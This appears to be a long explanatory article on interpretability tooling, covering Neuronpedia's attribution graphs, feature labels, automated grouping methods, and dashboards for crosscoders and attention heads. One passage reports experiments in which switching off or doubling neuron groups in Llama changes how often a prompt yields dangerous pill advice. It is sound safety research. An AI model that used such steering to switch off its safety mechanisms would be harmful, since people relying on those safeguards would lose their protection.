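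The hypothesis predicts only that the model will name a capital other than Austin. It doesn't explain why the model chose Albany, and any of the other 49 state capitals would have counted as a success. Adding California is a stricter test, because the hypothesis then predicts one particular city.

No California feature was active on the Dallas prompt, so the graph has no node for one. The interface lets readers search for features outside the graph, choose a token position for them, and set their strength. Lin recommends looking in the later layers, but a late feature may promote the word "Sacramento" directly, without going through the "capital" step. A reader could check the feature's logit effects for "Sacramento", or suppress "capital" while adding the California feature. If the California feature works through the "capital" step, suppressing "capital" should change the answer from Sacramento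 to California.

Hanna and colleagues ran a similar test with the library and measured the probabilities. They found the California features by tracing the same question about Oakland. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values (presumably those from the Oakland prompt). Their figures are for a rewording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in":

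| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | outside the top five | 30.3% |
| San | outside the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Sacramento is now the top answer, but Austin is still third, even though the Texas features have negative values they could never reach in normal use. This may be partly because there is a second route to Austin. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 post on Neuronpedia by researchers from five organizations, describes a Gemma graph for the same rewording that has paths directly from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas.

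Steering doesn't measure how much each route contributes. Strong negative values can also cancel the shortcut's effect, so a changed answer doesn't mean the model normally relies on Texas alone. The tests also change whole groups of features, which makes them weak evidence about any single node. Lin writes that the results don't prove the hypothesis but are "pretty strong evidence" for it. That seems fair for the claim that Gemma uses the state to find the capital on this prompt.

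The tests don't show whether it does so for other cities. The joint post compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", which are records of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds any two numbers. To make the general claim about capitals, a researcher would have to repeat the tests for many cities and look for features that play the same role each time.

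The library can also steer a model as it generates longer text. Gemma continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout generation, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The output switched to English but was still about basketball, which supports their reading that the graph has separate features for language and sport.

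### Compared with Anthropic's explorer

Neuronpedia kept the four panes of Anthropic's interface. Its biggest addition is a server that lets visitors choose their own prompts. Readers of the papers by Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues could explore only prompts that Anthropic had chosen, on models they couldn't run. The models available on Neuronpedia are much smaller, however, and according to the joint post, the mechanisms found in such models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

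Sharing is easy because a graph's web address also stores the pinned nodes, the supernodes and their labels. Anyone who opens the Dallas link sees the same five groups and can check the features in them. Visitors can also save a smaller graph and load it later.

Anthropic's design puts all of a prompt's tokens side by side in one pane, which becomes cramped after about a dozen. In August 2025 Neuronpedia added an "Expand" button that spaces out the columns and lets the reader scroll sideways in graphs of more than 16 tokens. This makes nodes easier to select but doesn't reduce the number to read.

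Neuronpedia added more tools in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. A "Remix" button lets users edit the prompt of an existing graph and generate a new graph from it. For Gemma 2 2B, users can switch between the Gemma Scope transcoders and a CLT to check whether a path appears with both. The page also shows completeness scores for the full graph and for the user's smaller one. The second score is especially useful because a diagram with five labeled boxes can look like a full explanation when it leaves out most of the computation.

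The hosted version started with several restrictions, and Neuronpedia has since relaxed most of them:

| | At first | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models for new graphs | Gemma 2 2B | Also Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 |
| Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | One per layer | Also a CLT |
| Steering in graphs | Gemma 2 2B | Also Qwen3-4B |
| Prompt length | 64 tokens in August 2025 | No published figure for graphs |

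The 64-token limit was an obstacle for Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. One featured graph, made with transcoders from Hanna and colleagues, covers a chat in which the user asks the model's name. The question is four words long, but the turn markers, the reasoning and the start of the answer bring the text to 33 tokens.

Lin promised in August 2025 to raise the limit soon. A year later, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presented a faster engine that runs circuit tracing and the site's other tools. Lin writes that its speed allows the site to host larger models and accept more tokens in each application, but he gives no new limit for graphs.

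Even so, visitors can generate graphs for only a few of the 43 models on Neuronpedia, because a graph needs a transcoder for every layer and a model can appear on the site with dashboards for just one. The newest kind of graph, for Qwen3-1.7B, also has nodes for attention, which have their own dashboards.

### How far the library reaches

People who install circuit-tracer locally can study more models than the website offers. Hanna and colleagues used it on a model with 14 billion parameters on a single GPU, whereas the largest model in earlier open-source work of this kind had 2 billion. They recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B, which is available for free on Google Colab, and up to 40 GB for larger models.

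The first version of Circuit Tracer worked only with models supported by TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models. Hanna and colleagues then added the option to run models through another library, NNsight, which is slower and still experimental but supports many more models. Since version 0.3.1, which Chanin and colleagues announced in January 2026, users can trace any model in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, if they write a simple mapping for it. The package page for Circuit Tracer 0.5.0, which an outside account published from its own copy of the code, lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

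"Any model" still means one with a transcoder for each MLP. Someone has to train the transcoders, upload their weights, and describe where in the model each one reads and writes. They also have to compute every feature's top activations and upload them in Neuronpedia's format, so making dashboards for a new model takes as much work as before, even if the mapping is simple.

The library also gave researchers a common way to compare transcoders. For the joint post, four teams trained 11 types and tested them on several models. In tests of GPT-2 on 260 prompts, CLTs generally captured more of the computation than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically more. Lin thinks a single team would have taken longer to cover so many designs.

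Visitors to Neuronpedia had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, 2025, about two weeks after the launch. By August 6 the total was over 7,000, which appears to be the latest published count. The pace fell from more than 300 graphs a day to about 40. These totals leave out graphs that people computed on their own machines, and they don't show how many of the graphs anyone studied. Generating a graph takes seconds, but Anthropic estimated that understanding one would take a few hours.

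## Labels for graph nodes and groups

Labels matter more in a graph than on a feature's own page. A poor label does little harm on the page because the reader can check it against the texts right below it. A reader with 50 nodes on the screen is unlikely to study 50 dashboards, and may trust a poor label without ever opening the feature's page.

Dashboard labels also describe a feature in general, while someone reading a graph wants to know what the feature contributes on one prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives two examples from a graph for the Dallas prompt. One feature fires on "capital" in texts about loans and capital markets. "Capital (economics)" is a good label for its dashboard, but it would puzzle someone tracing how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The other feature fires on words such as "in", "from" and "the" just before a place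 name, and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". A label based only on the highlighted tokens would be something like "prepositions and articles", which leaves out the feature's part in producing a capital.

### How the older method writes and scores labels

Until June 2025, Neuronpedia's main labeling method was a version of OpenAI's procedure from 2023, in which one language model (the explainer) writes a description from the top texts and another (the simulator) tries to predict the activations from it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, extend this procedure to attribution graphs and score the predictions by their Pearson correlation with the real values:

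$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the real value on token *t*, *â<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values.

Suppose a feature activates at 10 on "page" in "see page 8 for details" and at 0 on the other four words. Given the label "numbers", a simulator would probably predict 10 on "8" and 0 elsewhere, for a score of −0.25. The label "the word before an 8" would score 1 with a simulator that could see the whole text, but the explainer is unlikely to propose that label because the highlighted token is "page".

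The test covers only when a feature fires, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the feature affects the output. For example, the test can't distinguish a feature that makes "8" more likely from one that merely tends to fire before "8".

### Neuronpedia's shorter labels

Two weeks after Circuit Tracer launched, Lin introduced a labeling method called np_max-act-logits. It gives the explainer the tokens on which the feature peaks, the tokens immediately after those peaks, and the tokens with the highest logit effects. If the tokens after the peaks share a pattern, the explainer must answer with "say" followed by the pattern. The instructions call for a very short answer and include examples of padding to avoid. The software then cleans up the reply.

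| Feature | Older label | New label | Evidence for the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, 14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" | The token after every peak was "8" |
| Layer 21, 5943 | A mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" | The top logit effects were all cities |
| Layer 21, 11060 | A 23-word description, partly inaccurate | "sounds" | Not stated |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, wrote the first of the older labels. A better explainer doesn't help much if its input lacks the relevant tokens.

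The new labels can still mislead. Hanna and colleagues placed feature 5943 in their group for saying a capital city. Its label comes from the tokens it promotes but doesn't include the word "say", so a reader can't tell whether the feature responds to cities or predicts them.

"Say 8" has the opposite problem. Lin notes that the feature's top logit effects are unrelated to the number 8, so the label rests entirely on what came next in the texts. The feature may promote "8" through the five layers after it, or "8" may follow for some other reason. To find out, a reader would have to suppress the feature and check whether "8" becomes less likely.

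Neuronpedia's staff ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, where logit effects are most useful, and made the results the default labels shown on hover. Lin expected the method to do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it often works from lists of tokens rather than whole passages, but he had not yet found such a case. His evidence that the new labels are better was a handful of examples, and he had no benchmark of how often they beat the old ones.

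Patel and colleagues later tested labels made by a similar but not identical method. GPT-5 mini wrote each label from five of the feature's top texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. Given the same evidence, a language model picked the right description out of ten 79.9% of the time. It also had to pick the five texts that activated the feature from a set of ten, and 85.4% of its picks were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. These are good results, but Patel and colleagues did not test older labels the same way, and they again used only top texts.

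There is some evidence that the weakness on long texts could matter. Arora and colleagues took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found each one's 20 top texts, and traced its activation back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. For more than half of the next tokens, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. The highlighted token and the word after it would therefore often give too little information for a label. However, Arora and colleagues tested only neurons, and transcoder features may depend less on distant text.

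### How a person forms groups

A feature page doesn't require anyone to decide which other features do the same job, but a graph does.

People often start at the output and work backward along the strongest edges. They open each feature's page, look at where the feature is active in the prompt and what it feeds, and merge nodes that seem interchangeable on that prompt into supernodes. Patel and colleagues counted an average of 33.7 grouped features in 6.6 supernodes per graph across 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand, for prompts such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" and "3 + 5 =".

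The right grouping depends on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, a reader might merge the features for several other Southern states but keep Texas separate, because only Texas leads to Austin. On a prompt about the American South, the reader might merge them all. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to cluster decoder directions, but these are the same for every prompt, so later attempts use more informative evidence about a feature's role.

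### Grouping by behavior on new prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related sentences. The software selects the most influential features in a graph, and a language model proposes concepts and writes a short "probe" sentence for each concept. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Warwick is", the probes include "The capital city of Rhode Island is Providence" and "A state in the United States is Rhode Island". Neuronpedia's API returns every feature's activations on every probe.

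Fixed rules then assign each feature to one of four roles. The rules in this table are from the 2025 version, and the examples are from a 2026 revision with a second author:

| Role | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | At least 80% of the probes peak on the same token | Fires on "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and "paintings" |
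| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | Active on most words of sentences about Delaware and its capital |
| Say X | At least half the peaks are on function words, in layer 7 or later | Fires on "by" in "was founded by" |

Sparsity here is (peak − mean) / peak. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 has a mean of 2 and a sparsity of 0.8, while one with 8, 10, 9, 7 and 6 has a mean of 8 and a sparsity of 0.2.

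A group gets its name from the word on which its features peak. "Say" features peak on function words like "is", so the software names their group after the nearest content word, searching forward from "is" and backward from "of". In the probe "The person who established a company is its founder", it searches forward from "is", finds "founder" and names the group "Say (founder)".

The 2025 version covers five prompts on Gemma 2 2B with a CLT. On the Michael Jordan graph, Birardi compared his groups with two simpler groupings of the same 39 nodes:

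| Measure | Probe prompting | Clustering by cosine similarity | Clustering by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members peak on the same token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Members have similar activation patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Geometric separation (silhouette) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The first two measures favor his method by design, because its rules sort features partly by the tokens where they activate most strongly. Neuronpedia's completeness score doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on which nodes a user pins and very little on how the user groups them.

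The 2026 revision has a better test. It suppresses one subject's groups and amplifies another's, then checks whether the second subject's answer appears in the model's continuation. In one successful case, swapping Nike's groups for Tesla's gave the next token "Elon" a probability of 0.82. As a control, Birardi amplified random features, with three random draws for each swap. The amplification strength was tuned in every condition:

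| Subject | Swaps | All groups | Best combination of groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states and capitals | 2,450 | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books and authors | 90 | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Companies and founders | 132 | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings and painters | 90 | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The "best combination" for each swap is chosen from seven after seeing the results, so "all groups" is the fairer comparison with random features. Using all groups still works clearly better than random features for states, but most painting swaps fail. The success criterion is also lenient, since the right name can appear anywhere in the continuation.

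In one experiment, Birardi compared his groups with human-made ones, using a public Dallas graph on Neuronpedia in which someone had pinned 22 features and named five groups. He tried to make the model answer "Austin" to a question about a city in each of the other 49 states. His groups worked for 40 states and the human ones for 38. Amplifying the 100 most influential features worked for 6, and the human groups with shuffled labels worked for none.

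Part of the gap between 40 and 6 comes from the number of attempts, because the labeled groups had seven combinations to try and the top 100 features had only one. Per attempt, the success rates were 30.1% for his groups, 26.2% for the groups a person made and 12.2% for the top 100. The person's groups came close to his success rate with far fewer features, an average of 4 amplified at a time compared with 96.5.

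A group's name can be too broad even when intervening on the group has a sensible effect. Amplifying the Kansas groups on a question about Vermont produced "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas but not its capital, so the features apparently represented Kansas cities in general.

Birardi chose the thresholds by hand. Moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features, so few features are close to a boundary. But when he didn't fix the number of categories in advance, clustering methods produced between 8 and 13 rather than four. The list of function words is in English, and the method failed on a French prompt until he added French words and probes.

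### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues object that top activations and logit effects, the usual evidence for grouping units, don't show which distant words caused a unit to fire or how the unit affects later tokens. Their system, ADAG, instead traces each unit's causes and effects on the prompts under study. ADAG can handle various kinds of units, but their experiments use neurons.

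For a neuron with activation *m*, the system computes one number for each input token *i* and one for each likely output token *j*:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial m}$$

The first estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from token *i*, whose vector is *x<sub>i</sub>*. The second estimates how much the neuron adds to the score of output *j* along all routes through later layers. Together, the two lists of numbers form the neuron's attribution profile.

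To compare two neurons, the system takes the cosine similarity *A* of their input lists and the cosine similarity *C* of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in different directions, *A* might be 0.9 and *C* only 0.1. Their harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If the effects are opposite, *C* is negative and the similarity is zero. The system averages *S* over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into as many groups as the user chooses.

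Arora and colleagues tested their grouping method on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, no more than 0.05% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. Steering with a group whose members have opposing effects would change the output little. The researchers did not measure how closely their groups match groups made by people.

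Arora and colleagues compared a language model's descriptions of groups with an expert's. The model writes up to 20 candidate descriptions of what activates a group and of what the group promotes, and the software keeps the one with the highest simulator score. The expert wrote descriptions from the same examples for eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. The average scores for what activates a group were almost equal (0.774 for the model and 0.779 for the expert). For the effect on the output, the model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. Arora and colleagues call the model "vastly better" at describing this effect, but it had up to 20 tries at each description, and another language model did the scoring.

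With the whole system running automatically, Llama answered the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labeled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off individually.

Arora and colleagues also applied the system to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. The system traced the model on about 150 variants of the prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. The table shows how often the original prompt produced harmful advice when they switched a group off or doubled its activations. The rate was 28% without any change.

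| Automated label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits well, since removing a safety mechanism should make harmful answers more common. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should also have increased harmful answers, but it eliminated them. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their rate, although the label implies that the rate should have fallen. According to Arora and colleagues, the third group, "urgent medication reminders", seems to serve general instruction-following, which its label doesn't suggest. The groups clearly affect the behavior, but at least two of the five labels imply the wrong direction.

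The method also needs a set of related prompts, and a person has to choose the number of groups. It does not yet explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel and colleagues take the simplest approach. They give GPT-5 mini the features' descriptions and ask it to group the features. They generate their graphs with circuit-tracer, using Gemma 2 2B and the first Gemma Scope transcoders.

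The model first receives the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups. It then goes through the rest in batches of 50 and either assigns each feature to a group or leaves it out. In a final pass, it merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. The instructions require separate groups for features that represent a concept and features that promote it, such as "Texas" and "say Texas". Features for other senses of a word, like the economics feature, also go in a separate group, with a name such as "capital (general)". Grouping a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 costs about 60 cents.

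Patel and colleagues used the 15 hand-annotated graphs for the comparison with people. In the first test, a language model receives a description of the group and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. In the second, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

| Groups | Right feature | Right texts | Features grouped | Groups per graph |
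|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | | |

The automated groups have an advantage on the first test because GPT-5 mini built them by matching descriptions, which is also the model's task in the test. The people who made the other groups could also use a feature's position and connections, which are not part of the test. The second test shows almost no difference, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher (72.0% to 70.9%).

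Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with another country. Their pipeline produced a group for the right state or country for 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the model had left them ungrouped. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the names described features that influenced the answer.

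The pipeline did much worse on addition. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of its 1,885 group names described any arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by working out the last digit exactly and the size of the result roughly, on separate paths. Gemma may not add in quite the same way, but listing the symbols doesn't explain how any model adds.

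The groups on a sample of these graphs nevertheless scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. This also weakens the comparison with human groups, because an annotator who grouped every feature for "+" would score well.

The low cost lets researchers search for graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten, finding two worth reporting. In one, the model continued the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had groups for rivers although the prompt doesn't mention water, and a longer continuation read "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have represented the river before it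 wrote the name.

Patel and colleagues tested one model, one set of transcoders and one annotating model. Their pipeline does not use each feature's layer or token position, or the edges between features. It can therefore put two features with similar descriptions in the same group even if one feeds into the other or they act at different points in the computation.

### Where the evidence for a group comes from

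The description-based pipeline depends completely on the dashboard. Neuronpedia supplies the five texts for each feature, and the promoted tokens are the usual logit effects. When Patel and colleagues tried the same pipeline on neurons, they had no hosted dashboards, so they had to collect the texts and compute the token lists themselves. Anything misleading about top activations therefore carries over into the groups, where it is harder to notice because the reader sees only a name.

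Probe prompting groups features by measuring each one on new sentences, so it doesn't need their top activations. But Birardi did use a top activation to check one of the names his software produced. The software had named a feature "(texas) related", while its existing label was "AssemblyCulture". The feature's strongest example on Neuronpedia was a Texas government document that mentioned Texas and Austin. Birardi took this as support for the new name, although a single example is weak evidence.

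ADAG comes closest to replacing the dashboard, yet it keeps much of the format. Its explainer still reads texts with highlighted tokens, but the texts are the prompts under study and the highlights mark the words that caused a neuron to fire. A list of outputs that a group promotes or suppresses replaces the logit effects, and it takes into account what happens in later layers. This is better evidence than a dashboard for what a group did on those prompts. But all the prompts in the capitals experiment are about US states, so the description of the "Dallas Texas" group can't show whether the same neurons also respond to cattle, oil or football. To find out, a reader still has to look at the neurons' top activations on ordinary text.

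## Features that needed a different dashboard

The standard feature page suits a unit that belongs to one place in one model, activates on single tokens, is never negative and is zero on most text. SAE and transcoder features meet these conditions. Crosscoder features span several layers or models, attention features depend on pairs of tokens, the units of one OpenAI model take both positive and negative values, and neurons in most current models are almost never exactly zero. Researchers had to change the page or build another one for each of these.

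### Crosscoder features

A crosscoder feature has a single activation at each token, so highlighted texts and range samples work as before. But it has a separate decoder direction for each layer or model, and the standard page has no panel showing where the feature acts.

The lengths of the decoder directions give a rough answer. For a crosscoder trained on a base model and its fine-tuned version, a common summary is

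$$r = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

If the lengths are 0.1 for the base model and 0.9 for the fine-tuned one, *r* is 0.9, and the crosscoder uses the feature almost entirely to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature. *r* describes the crosscoder and only indirectly the models, since the base model might have the same concept under a different feature. Each feature also has two sets of logit effects, because each model has its own decoder direction and output vectors.

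Connor Kissane, an interpretability researcher, adapted sae_vis for this kind of comparison in 2024 by making it take two models instead of one. Clément Dumas built a new tool from scratch, *Tiny Activation Dashboard* (Dumas, 2024). He writes in its notes that the existing dashboards were good but "very hard to hack on" when he wanted to add crosscoders.

He solved this by separating the display from the model. In the "online" version, the user writes one function that takes a text and some feature numbers and returns a table of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. The dashboard doesn't depend on what kind of network produced the activations. A ready-made class for crosscoders takes the base model, the chat model, the crosscoder and a layer number. The "offline" version displays stored examples, each consisting of a maximum activation, the tokens and a value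 for every token.

Dumas says that his tool is less complete than sae_vis or SAEDashboard. It mainly keeps one of the five conventions, the highlighted top activations. The tool makes crosscoder features easy to look at, but its stored examples have no place for decoder lengths, so users still have to work out separately which model a feature belongs to, a question specific to crosscoders.

### Why an attention head looks where it does

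An attention head compares the current token (the query) with itself and every earlier token (the keys), and gives each comparison a score. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and copies information from the keys in proportion to those weights. Explaining a head therefore requires explaining both why it attended to a certain key (the QK circuit) and what it copied from there (the OV circuit). A page that highlights single tokens can show that information arrived at a token, but not where it came from or why.

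Anthropic's first attribution graphs had the same gap, because they froze the attention weights. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill it. A head's score for query *q* and key *k* depends on the residual stream at both positions. If an SAE has rewritten each of the two vectors as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

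$$\text{score}(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)} \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

The *a*'s are activations, the *d*'s are decoder directions, and *W<sub>QK</sub>* is the head's weight matrix. Adding terms for the SAE's bias and error makes the sum exact. If a query-side feature has activation 2, a key-side feature has activation 3, and the weights between them give 0.5, that pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

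Anthropic's interface lists the pairs by size, with the query-side feature next to the key-side one, and hovering over either feature opens its usual visualization. The new list therefore connects pairs of existing feature pages without changing the pages themselves.

The method helped with the question about the end of World War II, where the earlier graph had shown little more than the letter "B" being copied. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible for the answer match on "correct answer" features, which are active on the text of option B. They tested this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. They still couldn't trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

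To use the list, a reader has to know which head carried an edge. This was hard to compute in graphs built from transcoders, because information can travel between distant layers through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. They could then give every head a "loading", its share of the edge. However, edges through an MLP are no longer linear after this switch and may hold only for the prompt under study.

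The loadings explained a difference that the feature pages alone could not. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and their labels don't explain why the answers differ. One set of heads carried the edge when the color matched the fruit, and another set carried it when the color didn't match. Raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one, only where those heads read the query, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

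The list of pairs explains a score, but a head's weight on one key also depends on the scores of all the other keys. A head may attend to a word mainly because something lowered the scores of the alternatives. The data include these negative contributions, but a reader has to find them by hand.

### Attention features as nodes in a graph

Kamath and colleagues ended by asking others to extend the open-source graph interface to attention. The OpenMOSS team did so using a different method, and since April 2026 Neuronpedia visitors have been able to generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

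OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. For attention it uses Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which is roughly a transcoder for attention layers. It predicts a layer's output from its input using many small attention units, few of which are active at once. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), each unit writes in a single direction, like a transcoder feature, but needs many more dimensions to match queries to keys. Performance fell sharply when the units had fewer matching dimensions than the original heads, so they keep the full number and share the matching weights in groups to save parameters.

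Lorsa features appear in the graph as triangles and transcoder features as circles. A triangle can receive information from an earlier token, which a circle never does directly. The graph can therefore show an attention step as a clickable node instead of hiding it inside an edge.

Transcoder and Lorsa features come from separate dictionaries, so a graph with both needs two sets of dashboards. Neuronpedia's numbering combines only a layer and a feature number, so feature 500 in layer 13 could be either kind. Neuronpedia therefore added an optional field to the graph file for a Lorsa source set. That set's pages have ordinary Neuronpedia addresses, such as the one for *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, which covers layer 13.

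The dashboard also still shows highlighted texts. As Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains, hovering over a highlighted token now brings up its "Z pattern", which shows how much earlier tokens contributed to the feature's activation there. Logit effects need no new definition either, because the feature has a single output direction.

The reasons for the attention are in the panel that lists a node's connections. It shows the strongest pairs of query-side and key-side features, as in Anthropic's version, and also a "marginal" list for each side, which adds up everything a feature contributes across its partners. Suppose two query-side features, A and B, interact with two key-side features, X and Y:

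| | X | Y | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | 4 | −1 | 3 |

A is in the strongest pair, but B has the larger total because A's two effects partly cancel. Someone reading only the marginal list would underrate A.

Some of these contributors aren't in the visible graph, because pruning keeps features that pass information toward the output, and a feature can help steer attention without passing on much information itself. Neuronpedia stores such features in a separate part of the file so that the panel can list them without adding unconnected nodes to the graph.

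These graphs are easier to read than those from Anthropic's method, but further from the model. Kamath and colleagues decompose the attention scores of the model's real heads, whereas Lorsa learns its own matching weights. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that these weights don't simply copy the original ones. Lin and colleagues write that the contributors "tell us why" a Lorsa feature attends somewhere. That is true of the replacement, but it applies to Qwen only if Qwen's heads attend for the same reasons.

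### HeadVis and pages for whole heads

A third approach leaves the heads undivided and gives each one a page. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presented a tool that Anthropic built for this. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced such pages on Neuronpedia for over 36,000 heads in 37 models.

A HeadVis page colors each token by the largest attention weight it gives to any other token. Hovering over it draws lines to the tokens it attends to and, in another color, to the later tokens that attend to it. Most of the five conventions have a counterpart, although they look quite different:

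| Convention | On a HeadVis page |
|---|---|
| Highlighted top activations | Texts with the largest attention weights, plus lists of the query and key tokens with the highest average attention |
| Range samples | Ten intervals, from the strongest examples to the weakest |
| Logit effects | No fixed list, because a head can write in many directions |
| Short label | Readers sort heads by computed scores |
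| Permanent address | The model, the layer and the head's number |

One of the scores measures induction, the kind of copying Haiku used to continue the second "Aunt" with "Sally". Lin and Chanin used this score to pick an induction head from the 192 heads of a small Qwen model. In one of its top texts, the head attends to earlier mentions of a beetle called *Glenea anticepunctata*.

Instead of logit effects, a reader can see which features account for the attention between two chosen tokens and for what the attention head copied. According to Anthropic's *headvis* repository, this requires a trained dictionary, such as an SAE, and either a live server or precomputed results, none of which basic pages need.

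Top examples can be even less representative for attention heads than for features. Kamath and colleagues had found a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but when Luger and colleagues looked it up, none of its top examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to pick out, more generally, content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, though Luger and colleagues still aren't sure that this is one behavior.

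They had more success with a head in an early layer that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. Its page showed three unrelated behaviors. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. A plot of the head's internal vectors separated the three behaviors into clusters. But neither the examples nor the plot showed that the behavior with years stops at 1986. They found this only by testing one year after another.

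Another head mostly attends between places, but its top texts didn't make clear why. In one, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attends to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, though one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They then returned to the "Ivory" example, which came from a text about a trip to Zambia, and found that an earlier head had copied Zambia features onto the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

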